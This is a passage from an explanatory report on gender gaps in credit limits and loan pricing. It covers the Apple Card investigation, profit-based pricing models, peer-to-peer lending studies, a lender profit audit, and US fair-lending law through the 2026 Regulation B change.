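In this analysis the total gap was $1,499. Differences in characteristics accounted for $163, or 11 per cent, and the third part for $24. The remaining $1,313, or 88 per cent, came from differences in how much those characteristics counted for men and women. The most important of these differences were in the number of cards and the credit score, which were both associated with more credit for men than for women. Income was associated with more credit for women than for men.

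The 88 per cent is the share not explained by measured differences between women and men. It also includes the effects of anything missing from the data, so it is not an estimate of discrimination. The researchers did not know people's current income, jobs, education or marital status. They also did not know people's circumstances when they opened each card, or which cards they had chosen to apply for.

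The effect of an issuer's profit forecasts would be hidden in the same 88 per cent. If issuers gave women lower limits because they expected them to spend less, women would have less credit than men with the same score, income and number of cards, as they do in this sample. Lower pay when they opened the card would have the same effect, since US rules require issuers to consider whether an applicant can afford the payments.

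Blascak and Tranfaglia found some evidence that pay and employment matter. In counties that had suffered mass layoffs, the gap fell to about $280 and was no longer statistically significant. Men lost their jobs at a higher rate than women in 90 per cent of these layoffs. Where women were hit harder, the gap widened. The researchers think the most likely causes are differences in income and in how people seek and manage credit. They consider deliberate unequal treatment unlikely because issuers have largely automated their decisions, but add that automated systems can also produce biased results. The layoff evidence cannot distinguish the effect of affordability from that of expected profit, because someone who loses her job is both less able to repay and likely to spend less.

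### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known dispute over women's credit limits concerned the Apple Card, which Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, not Apple, set the credit policy and decided who got a card and how much credit they received.

On 7 November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property in common. DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate* identifies him as David Heinemeier Hansson and reports that his wife had the higher credit score. He blamed sex discrimination and said customer service could not explain the algorithm's decision.

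Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. "I got 10x the credit limit," he wrote in a tweet reproduced in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. He said the couple had no separate bank accounts, card accounts or assets.

Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the two women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped its requirement that customers wait six months before appealing a limit. These changes ended the two disputes but did not show why the women's limits had originally been lower.

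The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Officials read several thousand pages of records from the two companies, interviewed witnesses and people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints, so they cover decisions the bank made before it came under public pressure.

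The officials analysed the decisions using regression, which compares applicants while holding other recorded facts equal. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no evidence of intentional discrimination against women or of unlawful disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group without adequate justification. However, they criticised the bank's customer service and its failure to explain its decisions.

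The Department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. In every case the bank could cite factors such as credit score, debts, income, use of existing credit and missed payments. Spouses who believed they had identical finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card.

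The Apple Card's rules made such differences matter more. Many couples share a card by making one partner an authorised user, who can spend on the other's account without a credit check. The Apple Card did not allow this, so each partner had to apply alone. Applicants could count a spouse's income as well as their own, but not a spouse's credit history. A woman who had spent for years as an authorised user on her husband's cards might have had a weaker credit history than his, because lenders may give that kind of record less weight.

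The regulator had access to the bank's own data, so its findings are far stronger evidence than a handful of tweets, which came only from couples who were surprised by their limits. But it did not publish its regression results, the characteristics it held equal, or the average limits and approval rates for women and men. Its conclusion would hold even if women had received much lower limits on average, as long as men with similar credit histories had received similar limits.

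Differences in scope and data may explain why Blascak and Tranfaglia found a gap and the Department did not. Blascak and Tranfaglia measured the total limit that people had built up over years on all their cards, without data on current income. The Department examined first decisions on one card, using the bank's own underwriting data.

### Was the model maximising profit?

A popular guess about the case is that the algorithm maximised profit and predicted that the wives would spend or borrow less on the card. This would fit what the couples described if most of their household spending had gone through the husbands' accounts.

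No public evidence from the investigation supports it. The Department's findings do not cover profit, revenue, lifetime value or what the bank's model predicted. The reasons Goldman Sachs gave for individual decisions are all ordinary measures of credit risk and ability to pay.

Those reasons do not rule out the guess, because a model of profit can use the same inputs as a model of default. For instance, heavy use of existing credit suggests both a higher risk of default and more interest income for the bank. The regression does not rule out the guess either. If the regulator controlled for the facts that the bank used to forecast profit, women and men would appear to be treated equally whether the model predicted profit or default. The regression would be more likely to reveal a profit model that penalised women through inputs the regulator had not controlled for, such as the kinds of shop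 they used.

Two other details in the Department's account weakly suggest that the bank was assessing risk. For some months after the launch, Goldman Sachs gave certain applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they shared their record of buying Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. Past purchases are an obvious basis for predicting future spending, but according to the Department, the bank stopped because the data did not make its underwriting more accurate. The bank later created a programme to help rejected applicants qualify, and told them to pay on time, reduce their debts and clear overdue balances. A customer who reduces her card debt becomes less risky but also pays less interest.

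Late fees make men more valuable customers in the worked example of a loan app, but they should not have done so here, because Apple advertised its card as eliminating fees. Interest and interchange could still have made men more valuable.

If the wife's credit score was higher, as reported, the limit depended on more than that score. But income, existing debts and the length and variety of a credit history could all have made the difference without any forecast of profit. The size of the gap does little to show whether such a forecast was used. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues used, the average starting limit for the highest score group was only 2.7 times that for the lowest, so a 20-fold difference between two people who shared their finances would be extraordinary with or without a profit forecast.

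Internal records would settle the question if they showed what outcome the model was trained to predict and what rule turned its predictions into limits. The couples had no right to such an explanation because, as the Department points out, US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they approve an applicant and give her a low limit.

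## Loans on which women pay more

A lender that ranks customers by profit has no reason to reject women if it earns more from them than from men, but it may charge them more. This can easily happen with instalment loans, which borrowers repay in fixed monthly amounts, because lenders often set a separate interest rate for each applicant. A woman may pay a higher rate than a man who is equally likely to default, or the same rate as a man who is more likely to default.

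### The most profitable rate

Suppose a lender offers one-year loans of equal size at an interest rate r, and D(r) applicants accept. As before, p is the default probability, LGD is the share of the loan that the lender loses in a default, and c is the cost of funding each dollar. The lender breaks even at the rate

r₀ = (p × LGD + c) / (1 − p)

and its total expected profit, per dollar of loan size, is

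D(r) × (1 − p) × (r − r₀)

A higher rate brings in more from each borrower but drives some applicants away. Profit is highest where a small further increase would lose the lender as much as it gained:

D(r) + D′(r) × (r − r₀) = 0

D′(r) is the change in the number of borrowers as the rate rises, so it is negative. Economists measure price sensitivity as ε = −r × D′(r) / D(r). This is the percentage by which demand falls when the rate rises by 1 per cent of its current level. Putting ε into the equation above gives the pricing rule:

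(r − r₀) / r = 1 / ε

The left side is the share of the interest rate that lies above break-even. If ε is 5, a fifth of the rate is markup, and if ε is 2, half of it is. Competition keeps the markup small because borrowers can easily go elsewhere. With a break-even rate of 10 per cent and an ε of 20, the lender's most profitable rate is 10.5 per cent.

As an invented example, suppose 100 men and 100 women each apply for a $1,000 loan, and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. The lender pays 3 per cent for funding and loses 60 per cent of a loan when the borrower defaults. All the applicants would accept an interest rate of 10 per cent, but each percentage point above that drives away ten men and only five women.

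| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 10% | 10% |
| Break-even rate | 10% | 10% |
| Most profitable rate | 15% | 20% |
| Price sensitivity (ε) at that rate | 3 | 2 |
| Applicants who accept | 50 | 50 |
| Expected profit per loan | $45 | $90 |
| Total expected profit | $2,250 | $4,500 |

The women pay $50 a year more than the men for the same loan at the same risk. If the lender had to charge everyone the same rate, the most profitable rate would be about 16.7 per cent. At that rate, 67 women and 33 men would borrow, and the lender would earn $6,000. Separate rates raise its profit to $6,750. Compared with the single rate, they make loans cheaper for men and more expensive for women, so 17 women who would have borrowed no longer do.

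Women can pay more even if they are safer borrowers. If the women's default probability were 5 per cent, their break-even rate would drop to 6.3 per cent, but the lender's most profitable rate for them would still be 18.2 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for men.

The lender can do this without knowing anyone's gender. If it has offered different rates in the past, it can train a model to predict who will accept which rate. If an input such as occupation is linked both to being a woman and to accepting high rates, the model will tend to recommend higher rates for women.

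Borrowers' loyalty can lead a lender to charge less on a first loan, provided that the lender counts profit from later loans and that a high first rate would drive those borrowers away. If each woman who accepts also brings in an expected $45 of later profit, the most profitable rate for women falls from 20 to 17.5 per cent.

The rule also assumes that a higher rate does not itself cause defaults. If it does, the lender's best rate is lower than the one the rule gives.

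American mortgages show a similar pattern by race rather than gender. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era* that Latinx and African American borrowers paid $765 million a year in extra interest because they were charged higher rates. The researchers connect the higher rates to these borrowers shopping around less, which lets lenders charge more than they could under full competition.

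### A platform that began pricing with machine learning

The closest documented case for women is a peer-to-peer lending platform in China, which Chu, Sun, Zhang and Zhao studied in *Fintech and Gender Discrimination*. Women's interest rates rose after the platform began using machine learning to help set rates. Smith, who summarises the paper, says women were less price sensitive, so the platform could raise its revenue by offering them loans at higher rates. The model had not rated women as riskier or less creditworthy.

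If women's rates rise relative to men's after a platform changes its pricing method, that is better evidence that the method is responsible than a long-standing gap would be. If the gap existed only because women had always applied for different kinds of loan, it should have been there before the change. But the comparison would mislead if the mix of borrowers or the platform's other rules changed at about the same time.

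To show that price sensitivity was the cause, researchers would also need to know how women and men with similar risk responded to different rates. In the summary, Smith does not explain how Chu and colleagues measured this or say how much women's rates rose. The case is good reason to think that lenders have set women's rates by price sensitivity, but it does not show how much more women paid as a result.

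### Earlier peer-to-peer studies

An earlier study, *Gender Discrimination In Online Peer-To-Peer Credit Lending* (Chen, Li and Lai, 2017), found that women paid higher interest rates than men on one of China's largest peer-to-peer lending platforms, even though they defaulted significantly less. Women were also more likely to get funding. A conference version of the study identified the platform as PPdai (Chen, Li and Lai, 2014).

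Chen, Li and Lai conclude that two kinds of discrimination coexisted. In *statistical discrimination*, lenders use a person's group to predict something they care about, in this case profit. In *taste-based discrimination*, they favour or avoid a group because of their own preferences, even if it costs them money.

However, a higher rate on a peer-to-peer loan may be the borrower's own choice. *Gender bias in p2p lending*, a research project, points out that borrowers may offer high rates to get funded sooner or to improve their chances of funding. If women did this more often than men, they would both pay more and get funded more often, which is the pattern on PPdai. This could happen even if investors treated women and men who made the same offers alike. Women who offer high rates to be surer of funding are in a sense less price sensitive, but no pricing algorithm has singled them out.

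In *The Gender Gap in Peer-to-Peer Lending*, Chen, Huang and Ye found that loans to women on Renrendai, another large Chinese platform, had fewer defaults and higher expected profit than loans to men. They report in a summary published by the Asian Development Bank Institute (ADBI) that women were still only about as likely as men to get funding. They conclude that women had to offer investors more profit for the same chance of a loan.

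Higher profit doesn't prove that women paid higher rates, because lenders also earn more when borrowers are less likely to default. In the invented example, a loan at 15 per cent earns the lender $82.50 if the borrower's default probability is 5 per cent, and $45 if it is 10 per cent. Chen, Huang and Ye also think that most investors on such platforms were too inexperienced to judge risk accurately. If investors failed to notice how well women repaid, the cause was misjudged risk, not price sensitivity.

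Other evidence suggests that investors favoured women. In *Gender Animus Can Still Exist Under Favorable Disparate Impact*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2022) studied whether differences in funding on a prominent Chinese platform matched the returns that loans earned. According to slides on an earlier version, *Unwarranted Gender Disparity and Its Drivers in Online P2P Lending* (2022), they compared women's and men's loans that had identical returns. Because a loan that never got funding has no repayment record, they used a survival model to predict its return. Among loans with the same return, women's were more likely to get funding.

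Studies more often compare women and men with similar loan requests. Shen and colleagues calculated that this method would have understated the favouritism by 44.6 per cent. Loan characteristics accounted for 37.1 per cent of the gap, and comparing only similar loans misses any favouritism that works through those characteristics.

This result is about who gets funding, so women could still have paid more for their loans. It also does not establish what investors thought of women. In the slides, Shen and colleagues concluded that investors either preferred lending to women or believed that women repaid better. According to the later paper's title, hostility to women can exist even where the overall outcome favours them. For example, investors might fund women more often because they expect them to repay, yet still demand a higher return from them than from men.

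Human loan evaluators at an online micro-lending platform also favoured female applicants, both in their preferences and in their beliefs about borrowers, according to a model of their decisions in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022).

### The same rate for less risk

Women can also overpay when their rates are no higher than men's. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) examines 10,893 loans from a peer-to-peer platform in Lithuania. Men defaulted about 1.7 times as often as women, even though men earned more on average.

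Part of the difference could come from age, since the women were 40 on average and the men 35. In a regression on 9,707 of the loans that adjusted for age, credit rating, loan amount and education, men's odds of default were still 37 per cent higher than women's. Odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default, so if 7 per cent of women with a certain profile default, about 9.3 per cent of men with the same profile do. A second regression found no significant difference in the interest rates that women and men paid. Among loans at 11 per cent interest, men defaulted more than 3.6 times as often as women.

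With the loss and funding costs of the invented example, the lender breaks even at a rate of 7.7 per cent on a loan to the woman, whose default probability is 7 per cent, and at 9.5 per cent on a loan to the man, whose default probability is 9.3 per cent. If both pay the same rate, the lender therefore earns more from the woman. The study describes this as an implicit subsidy from women to men but does not estimate the amount.

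The study attributes this effect to the ban on using gender in pricing. Its claim that any model without gender will have the same effect is too strong, because other inputs can carry some of the same information. But the platform's credit ratings clearly left some of that information out, since women defaulted less than men in nearly every rating band. The study was done without access to the platform's scoring model, and nothing in the study suggests that the platform meant to earn more from women.

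### What a US lender earned from women and men

The most detailed evidence comes from an American company that makes personal loans online. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited 79,251 of its three-year loans from 2019. The company approved and priced loans automatically, and gave the researchers every input its risk model used, though not the model's scores.

Their method is a profit test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If lenders compete, care only about expected profit and judge risk correctly, they should earn about the same return from every group. Riskier borrowers would still pay higher rates, but the extra interest would only make up for the losses from extra defaults. A lender that consistently earns more from one group has charged that group too much for its risk.

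Default rates alone are a poor test of whether a lender treats women and men equally. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default probability below 10 per cent. If most of the women it accepts are near 2 per cent and most of the men near 8, the women will default less, even though the lender applied the same rule to everyone. Comparing returns largely avoids this problem, because a lender that prices accurately should have charged the safer borrowers lower rates.

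Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return. It is the yearly rate i at which

amount lent = Σ C(t) / (1 + i)^(t/12)

where C(t) is the amount that borrowers pay in month t. A lender that makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 20 per cent, and gets nothing back on ten of them, receives 90 × $1,200 = $108,000 for the $100,000 it lent. Its return is 8 per cent, though every borrower agreed to pay 20.

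The researchers pooled the payments from all women and from all men, and calculated a return for each group.

| Three-year loans made in 2019 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of loans | 31,383 | 34,375 |
| Average loan | $9,418 | $9,077 |
| Average annual rate charged | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Default rate | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Internal rate of return | 9.1% | 8.3% |

As in Lithuania, women paid almost the same rate as men but defaulted less. The lender's annual return was 0.8 percentage points higher on loans to women. Loans to women also returned more within each racial group, and when the researchers averaged the returns on individual loans instead of pooling the payments.

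A loan with a higher rate of return can have a lower lifetime value, as the woman's did in the earlier example of a loan app, because the rate ignores the size of the loan and, here, the lender's servicing and acquisition costs. The women in this sample borrowed slightly more than the men, but in the lender's records for 2021 to 2023, women who accepted loans borrowed $7,861 on average and men $9,067. If the 2019 returns still held, the lender would have earned about $715 a year on the average woman's loan and $753 on the average man's while the full balance was outstanding, before funding and other costs. It could then have charged women too much for their risk and still have preferred men as customers.

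### Risk aversion and shopping around

The profit test assumes that a lender cares only about the average return. A cautious lender wants a higher return from riskier borrowers, so it could earn more from one group simply because that group is riskier.

This lender did set higher targets for riskier loans. It based each target on the share of the loan it expected to lose:

expected share lost = (1 / P₀) × Σ f(t) × (P(t) − R(t))

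P₀ is the amount lent, f(t) is the chance of default in month t, P(t) is the debt remaining in that month, and R(t) is the amount the lender expects to recover. Men had higher target returns than women on average, and the lender later lost a larger share of the money it lent to men. Caution should therefore have made men slightly more profitable than women, but women were more profitable.

Men might also have been better at shopping around. If they accepted only cheap offers and otherwise borrowed elsewhere, the lender would make less profit on their loans even if it priced everyone fairly.

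To test this, Coots and colleagues used the lender's records of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They used the 2019 loans to fit a formula that predicted a loan's return from its size, its rate and the borrower's risk. They then calculated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. Men's loans would still have earned less than women's, so differences in shopping do not seem to explain the gap. This check is less direct than the comparison of target returns, because it relies on 2019 borrowers to predict returns on loans that many later applicants never took.

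The check also does not show whether women were less price sensitive. Among approved applicants, 15.4 per cent of women and 13.8 per cent of men accepted a loan, and the women who accepted paid slightly higher rates, averaging 25.6 per cent compared with 25.2 per cent for men. Lower price sensitivity would fit these figures, but so would having fewer offers from other lenders or wanting different kinds of loan. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing how similar women and men responded when the lender changed the rate.

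### Misjudged risk or deliberate pricing

A profit gap alone cannot show whether a lender misjudged women's risk or charged them more on purpose. In the invented example, the lender charged women 20 per cent because they were less price sensitive, and earned $90 from each woman and $45 from each man. A second lender might ignore price sensitivity and aim to earn $45 on every loan. It correctly estimates men's default probability as 10 per cent and charges them 15 per cent. But it overestimates women's as 15.6 per cent when it is also 10, so it charges them 20 per cent and earns the same $90 from each woman.

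The two lenders have the same rates, defaults and profits. A calibration check would distinguish them, because only the lender that misjudged risk predicted more defaults among women than occurred.

Coots and colleagues could not check the company's predictions directly because it withheld its risk scores, so they built their own gender-blind model from the same inputs. The model predicted risk accurately for men but slightly overestimated it for women. Adding gender to the model removed the error. The researchers suggest that the permitted inputs may leave out something that affects default, such as whether a borrower has friends or relatives who can help in a crisis, but they had no data to test this.

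They also found that women defaulted slightly less than men who paid the same rate, which they take as a sign that the lender's own model made the same mistake. But deliberately charging women a larger markup would produce this pattern too, because a woman would then have a lower default risk than a man who paid the same rate.

The target returns are more useful for telling the two causes apart. A lender exploiting women's lower price sensitivity would aim to earn more from them, but this one aimed to earn slightly less. This makes misjudged risk the more likely explanation, provided that the targets determined the prices. The lender itself reported the targets, and Coots and colleagues caution that other auditors may not want to rely on such statements. They conclude that miscalibration explains at least part of the gap.

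For their purposes, the profit test does not have to separate the two causes. They argue that US courts accept only creditworthiness as a reason for such a gap, so a test that also detects deliberate pricing is working as intended. A lender that wants to fix the problem still has to know which cause is responsible.

The test has other limits. The lender had no record of applicants' gender, so it estimated gender from first names, but could not for 17 per cent of the 2019 loans. Wrong guesses would usually make the gap look smaller than it was, because they would count some women as men and some men as women. The data come from one company, and the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed at others.

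The test also covers only people who got loans. If a lender refused half of all female applicants at random and charged the rest fairly, it would earn the same return from women as from men and pass the test. The test would likewise miss women whom a lender refused because the loans they wanted were too small to be worth making.

### Credit scores that overstate women's risk

Many lenders set prices using credit scores from outside companies, so an error in those scores can affect women at many lenders at once. Liu and Liang found such an error in their study of subprime borrowers, which Bennett (2025) describes in an article for their university, *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*. Women's scores were about 6 to 8 points lower than those of men with similar payment histories, debts and lengths of credit history. But at any given score,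 women defaulted no more often than men, and sometimes less.

The repayment result matters more than the 6 to 8 point gap, because if women with lower scores had also defaulted more, the gap would have reflected a real risk that the researchers had not measured. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes the women and men in this study as having identical risk profiles. This overstates the evidence, since Liu and Liang could control only for what was in their data.

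A few points can matter to applicants close to a cutoff, though they make no difference to many others. At the card issuer described earlier, the average credit limit for people one point above a cutoff was almost twice that for people just below it. Liu told Bennett that lower scores can also lead to higher interest rates and more refusals, and that the cost builds up each time a woman borrows.

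The scores were also slightly worse at predicting which borrowers would default among women than among men. This held for most of the loan types in the study, including instalment loans and lines of credit. Adding a few points to every woman's score would correct the average error, but it would not help a lender distinguish safe women from risky ones. Lenders would still charge some safe women too much and some risky women too little.

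Credit scores may overstate women's risk only among people with weak credit. In Blascak and Tranfaglia's sample of people with mortgages, women and men had the same average score and showed no significant difference in delinquency. A model that Coots and colleagues built from one lender's inputs did overstate women's risk among people borrowing about $9,400 on average, but that finding is about the model, not the credit scores themselves.

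## Whether profit can justify a gender gap in law

A lender that has no data on gender and predicts default accurately might still refuse more women than men because it expects to earn less from them. In the United States, the federal regulation in force since July 2026 allows this for most consumer loans, unless the lender chose its criteria to disadvantage women. Some states still require the lender to justify the gap, and so do the European Union and the United Kingdom. Whether profit is a good enough justification is unsettled, and none of the court cases described below involved a lifetime-value model.

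### Disparate treatment

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, prohibits US lenders from discriminating against applicants because of sex or marital status. The CFPB now writes the detailed rules in Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which covers parts of a credit transaction including applications, standards of creditworthiness, refusals, and changes to existing accounts.

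Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A woman without direct evidence of it usually starts by showing that she applied and was qualified, and that the lender refused her while approving similar men. The lender then has to give a legitimate reason that has nothing to do with her sex. She can still win if she shows that the reason is a pretext.

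Profit works well as a reason when a model ranks a woman low because she asked for a small loan and ranks men who ask for small loans just as low. The lender has then treated her the same way it treats those men.

A lender cannot use sex itself to forecast profit, even if that would make the forecast more accurate. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* currently allows credit scoring systems to use only one protected characteristic, age, as a variable. The Supreme Court applied a similar principle to pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that they do, but ruled that the employer had discriminated, because many women do not outlive the average man. By the same reasoning, a lender could not refuse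 a woman credit because women on average borrow less.

Regulation B also rules out some forecasts that a lifetime-value model might make. In evaluating creditworthiness, a lender may not use statistics on how likely a group of people is to have children and earn less as a result. This restriction affects a ten-year income forecast more than a score that covers the next 24 months. A lender also may not penalize an applicant because her only earned income comes from a part-time job.

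A lender would take a risk by arguing that a profit forecast does not evaluate creditworthiness and is therefore exempt from these rules. In a disparate impact case, the lender may need to show that its forecast does relate to creditworthiness.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

A disparate impact claim challenges a neutral practice for its effect, so the applicant does not have to prove that the lender meant to discriminate. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B recognised such claims under the name "effects test". Under the old wording, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reproduces this wording in its article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections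 in Regulation B*.

An invented example shows how a claim would work. A thousand women and a thousand men apply for loans, and 800 of each pass the lender's default test. A lifetime-value cutoff then removes 320 of those women and 100 of those men, so the lender approves 480 women and 700 men.

The applicant first has to identify a practice and show that it causes the gap. Women's approval rate is 69 per cent of men's, and in employment cases US agencies treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a rough sign of adverse impact. The value cutoff caused the gap, since there was none until the lender applied it. Few real applicants could show that a practice caused a gap, because lenders do not publish their models and most have no record of applicants' sex.

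The lender then has to justify the cutoff. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another policy would meet the lender's need with less effect on women. She might propose a lower cutoff or a longer payback window.

Regulators never fully settled who had to prove what. The Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote Regulation B, revised its commentary in the Federal Register (1995). Every comment it received about the burdens of proof expressed concern about how it had described them, but the Board called this an evolving area of law and left the description almost unchanged. It did confirm that applicants could use the effects test to challenge neutral factors in credit scoring systems.

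### Is profit an adequate justification?

Some courts have tied the lender's defence to creditworthiness. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service, Inc. v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), heard in a federal district court in Illinois, small-business owner Jerry Bonner argued that the bank's practice of considering criminal records, including his own, disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The bank won, but the judge described a strict test under which a lender must show that its practice has a manifest relationship to creditworthiness and makes its credit evaluations more predictive.

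A federal appeals court wrote in *Lewis v. ACB Business Services* (1998) that ECOA was meant to prohibit only credit decisions based on characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness. This reading protects lenders that base decisions on credit risk. It also implies that decisions based on other reasons are open to challenge, though the court did not have to decide whether profit was one of those reasons.

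*Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008) is the closest case to the question of profit. Black borrowers challenged a policy that let loan officers and brokers add charges unrelated to a borrower's credit risk. Countrywide argued that market forces explained the difference in prices. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that other courts had rejected this argument where prices depended on subjective criteria beyond creditworthiness. This early ruling did not decide the case, and the policy relied on human discretion. A lender with an automated profit model could say its criteria are not subjective.

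Bartlett, Morse and colleagues conclude from such cases that lenders may use an input only to the extent that it helps to predict credit risk. In related work they propose testing each input by splitting it in two:

input = part explained by credit risk + remainder

If the remainder still differs between women and men, the lender should not use the input. Suppose women ask for smaller loans than men, and the size of the request does not help predict default. The whole difference is then in the remainder, so the input fails, even if it is one of the best predictors of lifetime value. Coots and colleagues rely on the same reading of the law in their profit test.

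In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*, Ritter (2012) summarises the courts' approach as requiring a practice both to relate to creditworthiness and to serve a legitimate and necessary business objective. On that view, profit can be part of a defence but cannot replace the link to creditworthiness.

The government has also rejected a commercial reason that did bear on lenders' losses. Blackpipe State Bank, in South Dakota, refused secured loans when the collateral was on an American Indian reservation. NCLC's *Appendix B Examples of Discrimination* (2025) reports the Justice Department's position that avoiding tribal courts was not a legitimate business justification for the refusals. The bank settled in 1994, so no court ruled on the point.

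Lenders can make a good case for a broader reading. The old commentary referred to a business need in general, not to creditworthiness. In a 1994 joint policy statement on lending discrimination, federal regulators listed cost and profitability as possible parts of a justification, though the justification had to be manifest, not hypothetical. One of the statement's examples is a lender that makes no home loans below $60,000 and so disproportionately excludes minority applicants. This is much like refusing women because the loans they want are too small. *The CFPB and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank critical of disparate impact claims, also gives cost and profitability as examples of business necessity.

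The strict reading is hard to apply in practice because even an ordinary default cutoff depends partly on what the loan earns. Its supporters can answer that a single cutoff applies the same trade-off to everyone. A forecast of each person's borrowing and fees adds a new reason to treat two equally safe people differently.

On the broader reading, much depends on how the court defines the lender's need. In the worked example of a loan app, the typical woman was worth $9.70 to the lender and the cutoff was $15. If the need is to avoid losses, a cutoff of zero would meet it, and she would qualify. If the need is to make the highest possible profit, hardly any alternative would meet it, and the third step would almost never help an applicant. A lender that loses money on small loans has a much stronger defence than one that earns less on them.

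### The change to Regulation B in 2026

On 13 November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the Bureau allowed 32 days for comments, received more than 60,000, and left the proposal substantially unchanged. It issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The 1995 sentence about challenging neutral factors in credit scoring has been removed.

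The lender in the invented example can therefore keep its value cutoff under the revised regulation. It would have to drop the cutoff if it had chosen an input because the input identified women, and had used it to exclude them.

The law is less clear when a lender discovers that its cutoff excludes many women and keeps it anyway. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. It ruled that lawmakers discriminated on purpose only if they adopted the preference at least partly because it would hurt women, and that knowing it would do so was not enough. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but if courts read the new commentary in the same way, a lender's knowledge of the gap would not by itself make the cutoff illegal.

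Opponents of the rule argue that the Bureau has misread the statute. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Fair Housing Act case, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The National Consumer Law Center argues that ECOA meets this standard, partly because the congressional committees that worked on it endorsed the effects test from employment law.

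Others expect the Bureau to win. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate impact claims and that the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau. Earlier decisions do not settle whether ECOA allows these claims. In 2005, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit assumed that borrowers could bring them but saw no need to decide. In 2006, the appeals court in Washington, DC expressly offered no opinion.

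Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The civil rights group National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three other organisations filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. In its complaint, the NFHA (2026) alleges that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October.

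The rule remains in force until a court sets it aside. A borrower can bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's interpretation, because federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since 2024. But even if the judge agrees with the borrower, ECOA protects lenders from liability for what they did in good faith under an official interpretation. Women who are refused loans while the rule is in force may therefore have no remedy under ECOA, even if a court later strikes it down.

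The rule also limits one way of offsetting a gender gap. For-profit lenders can no longer use sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. A bank therefore cannot pair a value cutoff with a loan programme for the women the cutoff excludes.

Lenders still have to give applicants the specific reasons for a refusal, and those reasons have to match the factors the lender actually used. If a lender using a value model refused a woman because the loan she requested was too small, it should not tell her that her credit was too weak. The same duty applies if a lender refuses her application for a higher limit, or if a card issuer closes accounts with low limits and keeps those with high ones, as a bank might well do after ranking its customers by value.

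### Mortgages and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the claims rest on the statute and the Supreme Court's *Inclusive Communities* decision. That decision gives some support to a profit defence. A business may keep a policy that is necessary to achieve a valid interest, and the Court wrote that entrepreneurs need latitude to consider market factors.

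As Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out, the new rule is likely to have its biggest effects on credit cards, car finance and personal loans. These include the products with the strongest evidence of profit-based lending.

For those products, state law is now the main source of disparate impact claims. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator, which looked for disparate impact in its Apple Card investigation, has reminded lenders that credit decisions that have a disparate impact may be unlawful. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to Ramzey Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys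 General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

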